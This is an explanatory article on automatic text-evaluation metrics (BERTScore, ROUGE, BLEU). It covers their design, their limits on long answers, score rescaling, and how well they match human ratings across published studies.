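Models such as BERT can represent words with opposite meanings similarly, largely because they learn by predicting hidden words from context. Both "rises" and "falls" fit the gap in "the risk of bleeding ___ with age", and they appear in the same kinds of sentence, so a model is likely to represent them similarly. They are also both present-tense verbs that describe a change in some quantity, and differ almost only in direction. A correct paraphrase may differ from the reference in grammar and style as well as vocabulary, which can put its tokens further from the reference's than those of a sentence with the opposite meaning.

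Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. One reference mentions a lack of knowledge of the German language, but its translation says "English" instead. Human raters put that translation 558th, while BERTScore put it 131st. Another translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had "5ft 11in". Human raters put it 124th, and BERTScore put it 551st.

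BERTScore also corrected some of BLEU's mistakes. BLEU ranked "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000" 441st against the reference "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs", while BERTScore ranked it 39th and human raters ranked it 119th. Zhang and colleagues picked all these cases because the rankings disagreed, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

### How did its inventors test it?

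The 363 systems in the original evaluation consisted of 351 translation systems and 12 captioning systems. The main test used 149 of the translation systems, from WMT18, the 2018 edition of the annual translation contest. These are the results for translation into English, with Pearson's coefficient for whole systems and Kendall's for single sentences:

| Source language | Systems | BLEU, systems | BERTScore F1, systems | BLEU, sentences | BERTScore F1, sentences |
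|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BERTScore's improvement over BLEU is most convincing for single sentences, where it was better for all seven languages, both into and from English. Still, a Kendall coefficient between 0.264 and 0.550 means that, ignoring ties, BERTScore agreed with people on roughly 63 to 78% of pairs. For whole systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was already close to 1 in most cases, leaving little room for improvement. BERTScore did worse than BLEU for Turkish, but that result is based on five systems.

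A score can correlate very highly with human ratings at the system level and still often rank the wrong system first. Zhang and colleagues mixed the outputs of real systems to create 10,000 artificial ones, then repeatedly drew 100 of them and checked whether the top-scoring system was also the one people rated highest. For Czech-to-English, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings over these systems was 0.978, but its top-scoring system was people's top choice only 17.5% of the time, compared with 13.4% for BLEU. For German-to-English, the figures were 82.4% for BERTScore and 80.3% for BLEU.

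#### Captions and shortened texts

For captions, BERTScore recall matched human judgments much better than F1 did. The human measure was the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. Across the 12 systems, this share had a correlation of 0.888 with recall, −0.105 with precision and 0.322 with F1. Its correlations with BLEU and ROUGE-L were close to zero. Zhang and colleagues still recommend F1 in general because it was the most dependable for translation, and most later papers report F1. The caption results suggest that F1 isn't a safe default for every task.

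A smaller experiment used sentences and short paragraphs that people or programs had shortened. BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.64 with ratings of how well the shortened texts kept the original meaning, compared with 0.51 for ROUGE-L.

#### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

PAWS ("Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling") is a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, but others differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A useful score should be higher for the paraphrases.

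The test measures how often a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared PAWS with ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora:

| Score | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

BERTScore did much better on PAWS than the overlap scores, which were barely better than chance. But it still ranked the pair with different meanings above the pair with the same meaning almost a third of the time. A version of BERT trained to recognise such pairs reached 0.831, so the task was difficult, but a higher score was possible.

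These experiments used translated sentences, captions, pairs of questions and short passages, but no long answers to questions. Good results on these texts are a reason to try BERTScore on longer answers, but they aren't direct evidence that it works on them.

### Which model and which layer?

BERTScore is a family of scores, because any suitable language model can supply the embeddings. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces an embedding for every token. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models and found that scores based on middle or slightly later layers usually agreed best with human ratings, while scores based on the last few layers were clearly worse. For English, they used translations from 2016 to choose layer 17 of RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT with 24 layers.

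The official package still uses RoBERTa-large for English by default, although Zhang and colleagues now recommend a newer model, DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, because it correlates better with human ratings. The package supports about 130 models, and scores depend on the model and layer used. Even a new version of the underlying software library can change them. In the documentation, the maintainers therefore ask researchers to report a settings code such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)". Without it, readers can't tell whether a difference between two papers' scores comes from the answers or from the settings.

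### What happens to a long answer?

The default model accepts at most 512 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text. Zhang and colleagues write in the package's documentation that BERTScore is undefined for texts longer than 510 tokens and that the package cuts off the excess. In English, 510 tokens are very roughly 400 words, and many chatbot answers are longer.

BERTScore truncates the reference as well as the candidate. A dangerous recommendation or an important warning in the last paragraph of a 900-token answer has no effect on the score. Two answers with the same first 510 tokens get the same score, however different their conclusions are.

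Other software may handle long texts differently. Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, part of a widely used metrics library, sets a maximum length of 512 but leaves truncation off by default, so developers need to check their own setup.

*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) used a dataset in which 31% of the summaries exceeded the 512-token limit. It split long texts into overlapping segments, embedded each segment separately and joined the results before matching tokens.

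Another solution is to use a model that accepts longer texts. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) replaced RoBERTa with Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, uses ModernBERT with windows of 8,192 tokens that overlap by 1,024. It matches tokens across the complete texts, using embeddings from layer 22, ModernBERT-base's last layer. Zhang and colleagues found that last layers worked poorly in the older models they tested, so this choice would be worth checking against human ratings.

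Methods like these cover the whole answer, but they produce a different score from the one Zhang and colleagues validated on single sentences.

### Why are the scores so high?

A BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1, but even unrelated English sentences score about 0.8 with RoBERTa-large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how the models arrange their embeddings. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that whole-sentence embeddings from BERT-like models all point in roughly the same direction, so two random sentences can have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.7. Token embeddings probably have a similar problem.

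High raw BERTScores are easy to misread without knowing what unrelated answers would score. *YESciEval* (2025), which covers scientific question answering, interprets scores near 0.9 as a high degree of semantic similarity, but this would be wrong if unrelated answers scored about as high.

*Baseline rescaling* is meant to make the numbers easier to read. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, to make a million pairs for each language and model. The average BERTScore of these pairs is the baseline b, and the rescaled score is:

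rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling turns a score equal to the baseline into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' package documentation, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.41.

Rescaling is off by default. It stretches all scores equally, so it can't change the order of the answers or improve the correlation with human ratings. Researchers who switch to another model may need to calculate a new baseline, as *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* did for Longformer.

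### The Reddit study

The narrow range is easy to see in a study of open-ended questions. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, gave four models 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. For the reference answers, they had Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four, summarise the replies that people had posted. The average scores, in percent, were:

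| Model | BLEU-1 | BERTScore F1 | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.57 | 83.29 | 1.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.71 | 83.33 | 4.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.58 | 84.03 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17 | 84.83 | 1.61 |

The highest BLEU-1 score is thirteen times the lowest, while the BERTScores differ by at most 1.54 percentage points. The brevity penalty probably exaggerates the differences in BLEU-1, since the models had to answer in under 50 words and many of the references were longer.

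Two examples from Krishnappa and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that the models preserved the meaning of the references while using different words. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma2-9B named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the reference didn't mention, and its answer got a BERTScore of 82.30%. When asked which words people say most often at work, GPT-OSS-20B gave a list ("Hello, thanks, please, can you, need, update" and so on), while the reference only described the kinds of replies people had given. That answer got a BLEU score of 0 and a BERTScore of 79.99%.

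The study doesn't report which layer it used or any rescaled scores. If it used the package's default settings, rescaling with the baseline of 0.831 would turn the four averages into about 0.01 to 0.10. The same answers would then seem to show almost no agreement (1 to 10%) instead of strong agreement (83 to 85%).

#### Comparing answers with the wrong question

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, checked what unrelated answers would score. It used five models and 11,528 questions, and compared each answer directly with the replies people had written, keeping the best match. It then repeated the comparison with each question's replies paired with an answer to a different question.

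Answers to the right question averaged 85.3% to 86.6%, depending on the model, and answers to the wrong question averaged 84.25%. After rescaling, the averages were 19.8% to 26.6% for the right question and 13.8% for the wrong one, so 0 was still not the right baseline for this data. Two Reddit-style answers are probably more alike than two random sentences from the web, and keeping the best match among many replies raises the score further.

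Krishnappa and colleagues recommend publishing such a random baseline with every score. A developer can compute it without human ratings by shuffling the answers and scoring them again.

#### What the narrow range does to comparisons

A difference in BERTScore has to be judged against the spread of the scores, not against a scale from 0 to 100. In the first Reddit study, Mistral-7B averaged only 1.54 points higher than Gemma2-9B, but scores for single answers varied so little that this gap was 0.91 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. On ROUGE-1, the same two models were 1.50 standard deviations apart.

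Pass rates are particularly sensitive to the choice of threshold. Mistral-7B would pass on 46.2% of its answers at a threshold of 85%, and Gemma2-9B on only 16.4%. At 75%, nearly all answers from both models would pass, including many that have little to do with the reference.

A large difference between two models' BERTScores may have nothing to do with the quality of their answers. In *RECOM*, the biggest gap between two models in BERTScore F1 was 0.53 standard deviations, but it shrank to 0.11 when Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for answer length. The human replies were typically 17 words long, and the models that wrote the shortest answers had the highest precision. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12 words and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33, although both had the same instructions.

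The five models may have been about equally good. The researchers had no human ratings to check this, and three LLM judges also found only small differences between the models. But the judges gave answers to the right question average relevance ratings of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, and answers to the wrong question an average of 1.2. BERTScore F1 separated the same two groups by only 1 to 2.5 points out of 100.

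## Do the scores stand for informativeness, fluency and similarity of meaning?

Papers often present ROUGE-1 as a measure of informativeness, ROUGE-L or BLEU-4 as a measure of fluency, and BERTScore as a measure of similarity of meaning. Studies in which people rated such qualities separately provide very little support for the fluency label and only partial support for the other two.

### Where the labels come from

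Papineni and colleagues wrote that a translation that uses the same words as the references tends to be adequate, meaning that it conveys the content of the original, and that longer matches account for fluency. They didn't test these two claims separately. BLEU scores agreed very closely with the ratings of the English-speaking judges, who rated only readability and fluency, and almost as closely with those of the Chinese speakers, who seemed to pay more attention to adequacy. The agreement with the English speakers therefore seems to be only weak evidence that BLEU measures fluency in particular. The precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words also ranked the five systems in the same order, so these data can't show that short and long matches measure different things.

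In the slides for the 2004 workshop, Lin wrote that ROUGE-N with n-grams longer than one word "estimates the fluency of summaries". However, Lin tested ROUGE only against ratings of how much content a summary covered. In the same slides, Lin described ROUGE-L as an estimate of how similar two texts are.

The now familiar version appears in *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words* (2016), which uses ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for informativeness and ROUGE-L for fluency. Liu and Lapata's *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) does the same in almost identical words. ROUGE-2, which Lin had linked to fluency, had become a measure of informativeness. Other papers use the labels differently:

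- *Unsupervised Abstractive Meeting Summarization with Multi-Sentence Compression and Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2018) treats ROUGE-2 as a measure of readability.
- *Improving Online Forums Summarization via Hierarchical Unified Deep Neural Network* (2021) uses ROUGE-L to indicate how well a summary preserves the reference's meaning.
- *A Data-driven Latent Semantic Analysis for Automatic Text Summarization* (2022) links ROUGE-1 to fluency.
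- *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) interprets a high ROUGE-L as a sign that the summary has the reference's flow of ideas and sentence structure.
- *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) uses ROUGE-1 for content coverage, ROUGE-2 for "local fluency" and ROUGE-L for sentence structure and order.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented Automatic Text Summarization* (2024), on the other hand, points out that ROUGE doesn't directly consider fluency at all.

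BERTScore's label is more consistent. For example, Oliva and colleagues call it a "semantic similarity" metric, while they class ROUGE and BLEU as measures of "lexical similarity".

### Studies that rated each quality separately

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 models released between 2017 and 2019. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which came from an earlier study, *Neural Text Summarization* (2019):

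- **Relevance:** does the summary select the important content?
- **Consistency:** does the article support everything in it?
- **Fluency:** are the individual sentences well written?
- **Coherence:** do the sentences form an organised whole?

Relevance is the closest of these to informativeness. A text can do well on one quality and badly on another. The experts gave one summary 4.3 for relevance but only 1.7 for fluency, as it ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The crowd workers tended to give similar ratings for all four qualities, and their ratings barely correlated with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' ratings to test the scores.

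These are the system-level Kendall correlations, with 11 references per article:

| Score | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

With so few models, a coefficient below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance, and small differences between coefficients mean little.

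The models in *SummEval* are old, and most of them copied heavily from the articles. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) tested the scores on summaries by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in eight languages other than English. The researchers collected about 20,000 ratings of coherence and completeness on a scale from 1 to 4. "Coherence" meant grammaticality and readability, so it is close to fluency, and "completeness" meant coverage of the main ideas. Because ratings in an earlier trial had clustered together, the researchers damaged a third of the summaries, for example by replacing nouns and verbs with their dictionary forms or by swapping names.

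The table gives Pearson correlations, with coherence first and completeness second. BERTScore used a separate model for each language.

| Score | Chinese, Yoruba | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.25 / −0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.23 / −0.18 |
| BLEU | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.07 | −0.30 / −0.10 |
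| BERTScore | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.20 / −0.03 | 0.17 / 0.15 |

The negative correlations for Arabic and Hebrew are partly due to how the text is split into tokens. In these languages, a single written word can combine several units of meaning, so whole words often fail to match. When Mondshine and colleagues split words into smaller pieces, ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence rose from −0.23 to 0.08.

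For English, *References Matter* (2025) applied the four *SummEval* qualities to summaries of 48 texts from 12 genres. Three computational linguistics students rated summaries written by people and by four LLMs, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. For individual LLM summaries, the scores had little or no correlation with the ratings for any of the four qualities. One reason may be that the ratings varied too little, since the LLMs' average fluency ratings were all between 4.68 and 4.82 out of 5. But anyone comparing current models also has to work with such small differences.

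*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with separate human ratings on seven datasets. The paper describes its evaluation as reference-free and doesn't state which text ROUGE compared the summaries with, so its results can't test labels that depend on a reference.

### Does ROUGE-1 measure informativeness?

If a reference contains the important points, an answer that shares many of its words probably makes many of the same points. This reasoning assumes that the shared words are the ones that express those points, and that other good answers would make similar points in similar words.

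The ibuprofen reference shows why the assumption about words is doubtful. Eight of its 14 words are "you", "should", "not", "with", "because", "it", "the" and "of". A candidate of only those eight words mentions no drug or risk, but its ROUGE-1 F1 is 16/22, or 0.727. The candidate "ibuprofen with warfarin raises bleeding risk" states the full danger but scores lower, at 12/20, or 0.6.

References aren't always informative either. In *SummEval*, the experts gave the news sites' own reference summaries an average of 3.77 for relevance. Ten of the 17 sets of machine summaries scored higher, including one made by taking the first three sentences of each article. Some references contained advertisements for other articles, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A summary that copied the invitation would have gained ROUGE points.

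Even good references differ in what they include. If ROUGE-1 measured informativeness, replacing one good reference with another shouldn't change the models' ranking much. *References Matter* tested this by repeatedly drawing one human-written reference per article and ranking 20 models by their scores against those references. The average Kendall correlation between two such rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.38 for BLEU. BERTScore's rankings were steadier, at 0.79, but the correlation fell to 0.17 in a similar test with four LLMs and texts from 12 genres.

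Still, there is some basis for calling ROUGE a measure of informativeness. Lin found that it correlated highly with content coverage in several tasks, and ROUGE-1's correlation with relevance in *SummEval* was 0.41. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) concludes that ROUGE and BERTScore indicate informativeness but aren't sufficient to assess a summary's overall quality.

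BERTScore may indicate informativeness at least as well as ROUGE-1. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several similarity scores, including these two, with human ratings of coverage for 126 summaries of arguments. BERTScore had the highest correlation of these scores with the human ratings, but it was only 0.40. When an LLM rated coverage directly, the correlation was 0.77.

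The informativeness label for ROUGE-1 is weak because the score doesn't single out that quality. In *SummEval*, ROUGE-1 correlated slightly more with fluency than with relevance. Mondshine and colleagues found that it correlated more strongly with coherence than with completeness in three of the four language groups. In Arabic and Hebrew, both correlations were negative, and the one with coherence was further from zero.

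### Do ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure fluency?

If the reference is fluent, any long stretches of words that the candidate shares with it are probably fluent too. But those stretches may not fit together, and a lack of matches isn't evidence of bad writing. Fluency depends only on the candidate, so a reader can judge it without seeing a reference.

ROUGE-L is especially unsuited to measuring fluency because it allows gaps between matching words. Leaving four words out of the ibuprofen reference gives "you should not ibuprofen warfarin because it the of bleeding". The result is ungrammatical, but its ten words are in the same order as in the reference, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 20/24, or 0.833, while Answer B, a fluent paraphrase, scores 0.154.

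BLEU-4 is stricter about gaps and gives the broken sentence a score of 0 without smoothing, but it gives Answer B a 0 too.

The same thing happens with real text. The human-written summaries in *References Matter* had an average fluency rating of 4.70 out of 5. When the researchers scored each one against the other human summaries of the same text, the average ROUGE-L was only about 27 out of 100. A low ROUGE-L score therefore doesn't mean that a summary is badly written.

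In *SummEval*, ROUGE-L's correlation with fluency was 0.26 and BLEU's was 0.33, both low enough to be chance. ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, reached 0.52. Mondshine and colleagues similarly found that ROUGE-L didn't clearly beat ROUGE-1 on grammaticality and readability in any of the four language groups. They found this even though they had deliberately damaged word forms, which should have helped overlap scores by making sentences ungrammatical and removing matching words at the same time.

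Lin's original claim about longer n-grams and fluency has slightly more support. ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.48 with fluency in *SummEval*, but that is no higher than ROUGE-1's, and copying may explain much of it. Sentences copied from a news article are usually fluent because a journalist wrote them, and they probably share phrases with references about the same article. The average length of the copied passages, which Fabbri and colleagues calculated without using any reference, had a correlation of 0.39 with fluency, higher than ROUGE-L's or BLEU's. An LLM can write fluently without copying, so the correlation between ROUGE-2 and fluency could easily disappear in LLM answers.

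Older research is divided. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which automatic scores assessed adequacy better than fluency, and a 2009 study in which most scores followed fluency more closely than accuracy. The tasks and systems differed, so a correlation with fluency in one setting is weak evidence that a score will track fluency in another.

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L reported side by side can also look like two separate findings. Fabbri and colleagues found that all the overlap scores correlated strongly with each other. Answers A, B and C in the ibuprofen example each have the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L score, so a paper using the usual labels would report that score once as informativeness and again as fluency.

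### Does BERTScore measure similarity of meaning?

BERTScore fits its label, similarity of meaning, better than the other two scores fit theirs, because it can score "increases" and "raises" as similar. If every token in one text has a close counterpart in the other, the texts are probably about the same things. To conclude that they also make the same claims, one has to assume that similarity between individual tokens amounts to agreement between statements.

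The scores often don't stand for informativeness, fluency and similarity of meaning. For example, "the drug lowers blood pressure but raises heart rate" and "the drug raises blood pressure but lowers heart rate" contain the same words but make opposite claims about both effects. Zhang and colleagues' test with scrambled sentences showed that BERTScore often misses such differences.

The human ratings don't directly test whether the scores measure similarity of meaning, because the raters in these studies compared summaries with the source text, not the reference. The closest quality in *SummEval* is consistency, which is whether a summary's statements agree with the article. Its correlation with BERTScore was 0.04 for F1, −0.19 for precision and 0.66 for recall, so the result depends almost entirely on which version a researcher reports. F1 correlated better with relevance (0.43), which suggests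 that it reflects the choice of content more than whether the statements agree with the article.

A low BERTScore doesn't reliably indicate a different meaning either. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), summaries by GPT-4o had a BERTScore F1 of 0.41 against 11 human references (presumably after rescaling, since raw scores for English are rarely so low). GPT-4o itself rated the same summaries 4.52 out of 5 for consistency and 4.74 for fluency. It may have rated its own work too highly, but the paper also cites earlier findings that BERTScore underestimates LLM summaries because they paraphrase so much, even though BERTScore was meant to handle paraphrase. Precision (0.34) was lower than recall (0.59), so some of the shortfall may come from content in the summaries that the references left out.

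### What would be more accurate?

The labels are reasonable approximations only under certain conditions, and a plain description of the calculation avoids most of the trouble:

| Usual label | When it is roughly right | More accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1: informativeness | For averages over many answers of similar length, if the references cover the important points and good answers would use similar words | Single-word overlap with the reference |
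| ROUGE-L: fluency | No general condition; a high score can come from broken sentences | Overlap with the reference in the same word order, gaps allowed |
| BLEU-4: fluency | Only for the matching runs of words, if the reference is fluent; a low score is no evidence of poor fluency | Overlap with the reference in runs of one to four words |
| BERTScore: similarity of meaning | For short texts that differ mainly in wording and not in what they claim | Average similarity between the tokens of the candidate and the reference |

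Researchers can test claims about fluency or informativeness by asking people to rate each quality separately, as Fabbri and colleagues did. *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words* had human judges rank summaries by informativeness and fluency together, so its rankings can't show how a summary did on either quality alone.

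## How closely do the scores follow human judgements of long answers?

ROUGE-L and BERTScore follow human ratings of long answers fairly well when a question asks for particular facts, and poorly or not at all when it asks for advice, reasons or opinions. Published correlations run from below zero to above 0.9, but the highest ones come from short answers and from comparisons of each model's average scores.

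### Factual and open-ended questions

The most direct comparison comes from Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*. They collected 5,236 answers from seven language models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The raters saw the question, the model's answer and a reference answer. The questions came from three datasets:

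- **WikiEval** has factual questions about 50 Wikipedia pages.
- **ASQA** has factual questions with more than one reading. "Who ruled France in 1830?" would be a question of this type, because Charles X abdicated that August and Louis-Philippe succeeded him.
- **ANTIQUE** has open-ended questions that people posted on the website Yahoo! Answers.

The models were GPT-3.5 and six small open models, all much weaker than current ones. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and the human ratings. The means are calculated here from the seven models' results and differ from the figures Xian and colleagues label "Average".

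| | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | 350 | 343 | 1,386 |
| ROUGE-L, published "Average" | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L, mean of the seven models | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L, lowest and highest model | 0.44 to 0.75 | −0.02 to 0.53 | −0.14 to 0.29 |
| BERTScore, published "Average" | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| BERTScore, mean of the seven models | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
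| BERTScore, lowest and highest model | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.03 to 0.34 | −0.10 to 0.26 |

On WikiEval, both scores did slightly better than GPT-4 acting as a judge, which reached 0.49 or 0.51 depending on how detailed its instructions were. On ANTIQUE, GPT-4 reached 0.83 or 0.85, while both scores were useless.

Xian and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of answer each dataset requires. WikiEval questions have closed answers, so a correct response must contain particular names, dates or events that also appear in the reference. A wrong response usually contains different ones, so overlap and correctness tend to rise and fall together.

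A question like "How do I get over a breakup?" has no such list, so a bad answer may share as many words with the reference as a good one. Differences in score then come mostly from wording and length.

Both scores did poorly on ASQA even though its questions are factual, probably because a long ASQA answer consists of a few short facts and a lot of connecting text, and ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight. Xian and colleagues also tested exact match, which only checks whether the answer contains the short correct answers. Its published average was 0.41, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE-L on the same answers and 0.42 for GPT-4o as a judge. Exact match is possible here because ASQA lists the short answers to each question, which nobody could do for most ANTIQUE questions.

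The three datasets also differ in their references, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the question and the reference. ANTIQUE's references are replies from a public forum, and a casual reply may be worse than the answer scored against it.

ANTIQUE's questions are fairly typical of what people ask chatbots. About 31% ask for reasons and 26% for instructions, and the rest ask for evidence, experiences, opinions in a debate or comparisons. When Xian and colleagues broke the results down by question type, they found negative correlations between human judgements and both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and concluded that the two scores were practically unreliable on this dataset.

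An earlier paper, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), reached a similar conclusion. Fangyuan Xu and three co-authors hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. None of the automatic scores they tested predicted the experts' preferences, although some correlated with narrower qualities such as coherence.

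#### Explaining a person's movements

*MobQA* (Asano, Kasuga and colleagues, 2025) found similarly weak results with an unusual kind of open question. It gave language models GPS records of where a person had been and asked them to describe the person's routine, compare two days or decide whether a day was out of the ordinary. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers using human notes on where the person was and why. People then kept only the references that were faithful to the data and informative.

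In a pilot experiment, the researchers compared several scores with human ratings of the same two qualities. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Score | Faithfulness, one day | Faithfulness, one week | Informativeness, one day | Informativeness, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
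| BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Four LLM judges | 0.38 to 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.60 |

ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgements was at or below zero for records of one day and weakly positive for records of a week. BERTScore did better on records of one day than on records of a week. Asano and colleagues conclude that the conventional scores are inadequate for this task, and they use an LLM judge for the rest of their work.

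One wrong time or place barely lowers a score that averages over words. The questions come from templates, so good and bad answers probably share many phrases. The dataset is also in Japanese, which is written without spaces between words, so overlap scores depend on how the software splits the text.

### Pooling answers from different models

The figures that Xian and colleagues label "Average" can't be averages of the seven models' correlations, because some fall outside the range of those correlations. BERTScore's "Average" for ANTIQUE is −0.24, but its lowest correlation for any single model is −0.10. GPT-4 with detailed instructions has an "Average" of 0.85, but its highest correlation for any single model is 0.84.

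The most likely explanation is that they pooled the answers of all seven models and calculated one correlation. They write that they assessed the correlation "across the entire dataset", which fits, though they never define the row. A pooled correlation also reflects differences between models, and these can reverse the result, as in this invented case:

| Model | Human ratings of its answers | Scores of the same answers |
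|---|---|---|
| P (short answers) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 |
| Q (long answers) | 3, 4, 5 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 |

Among each model's answers, a better answer always has a higher score, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Over all six answers, the coefficient is −0.41, because Q's answers are better but longer, and the score penalises length.

Something similar may have happened on ANTIQUE, since both ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. With about 198 rated answers per model, a coefficient within roughly 0.14 of zero could easily be chance, and six of BERTScore's seven results on ANTIQUE are in that range. So BERTScore had almost no relation to quality within most models. The figure of −0.24 suggests that someone using BERTScore to choose among these models could prefer the wrong ones, but it doesn't mean that a model's worse answers tended to get higher BERTScores.

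Pooling could also explain why the judge's figure is higher than any of its single-model results. If some models wrote clearly better answers than others and GPT-4 scored those answers higher, including the differences between models would strengthen the correlation.

The correlations also vary a lot from one model to another. On ASQA, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings of Mistral-7B's answers, but almost exactly zero for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Each figure comes from about 50 answers, so some of the spread is probably chance. Even so, a score validated on one model's answers may not work for another's.

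### Several references, written by doctors

A question with many good answers might be easier to grade with several references. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores on medical questions, most of which had at least two reference answers from medical professionals. Some questions came with photographs of wounds or skin conditions. Doctors rated the English answers about wounds and skin, and could disagree with the references. For general health questions in English, the researchers reused answers and ratings from LiveQA, part of a 2017 contest.

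BERTScore did much better here than on ANTIQUE. These are the Spearman correlations with ratings of overall quality in English:

| Score | LiveQA (general health) | Skin conditions | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| BLEU (a version for diverse references) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore F1, best-matching reference | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
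| GPT-4o as judge | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On LiveQA, BERTScore agreed with the human ratings slightly better than any LLM judge did. It was close behind the best judge on skin conditions but far behind on wounds. Averaging its scores over the references instead of keeping the best match changed its correlations by only 0.02.

Yim and colleagues also checked how often each score matched people's judgements of which of two systems' answers was better, or whether they were tied. BERTScore's agreement on LiveQA was only 29%, compared with 62% to 65% for the three strongest judges. Much of that gap probably comes from the rule for ties, which treated two BERTScores as equal if they differed by less than 0.05. Since BERTScores are usually close together, this rule could turn many correct rankings into ties.

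#### Why did BERTScore work better here?

This may be partly because medical questions have fewer good answers than questions about a breakup. A good medical answer has to name a plausible condition and a suitable treatment. Doctors' answers are also likely to be better references than forum replies.

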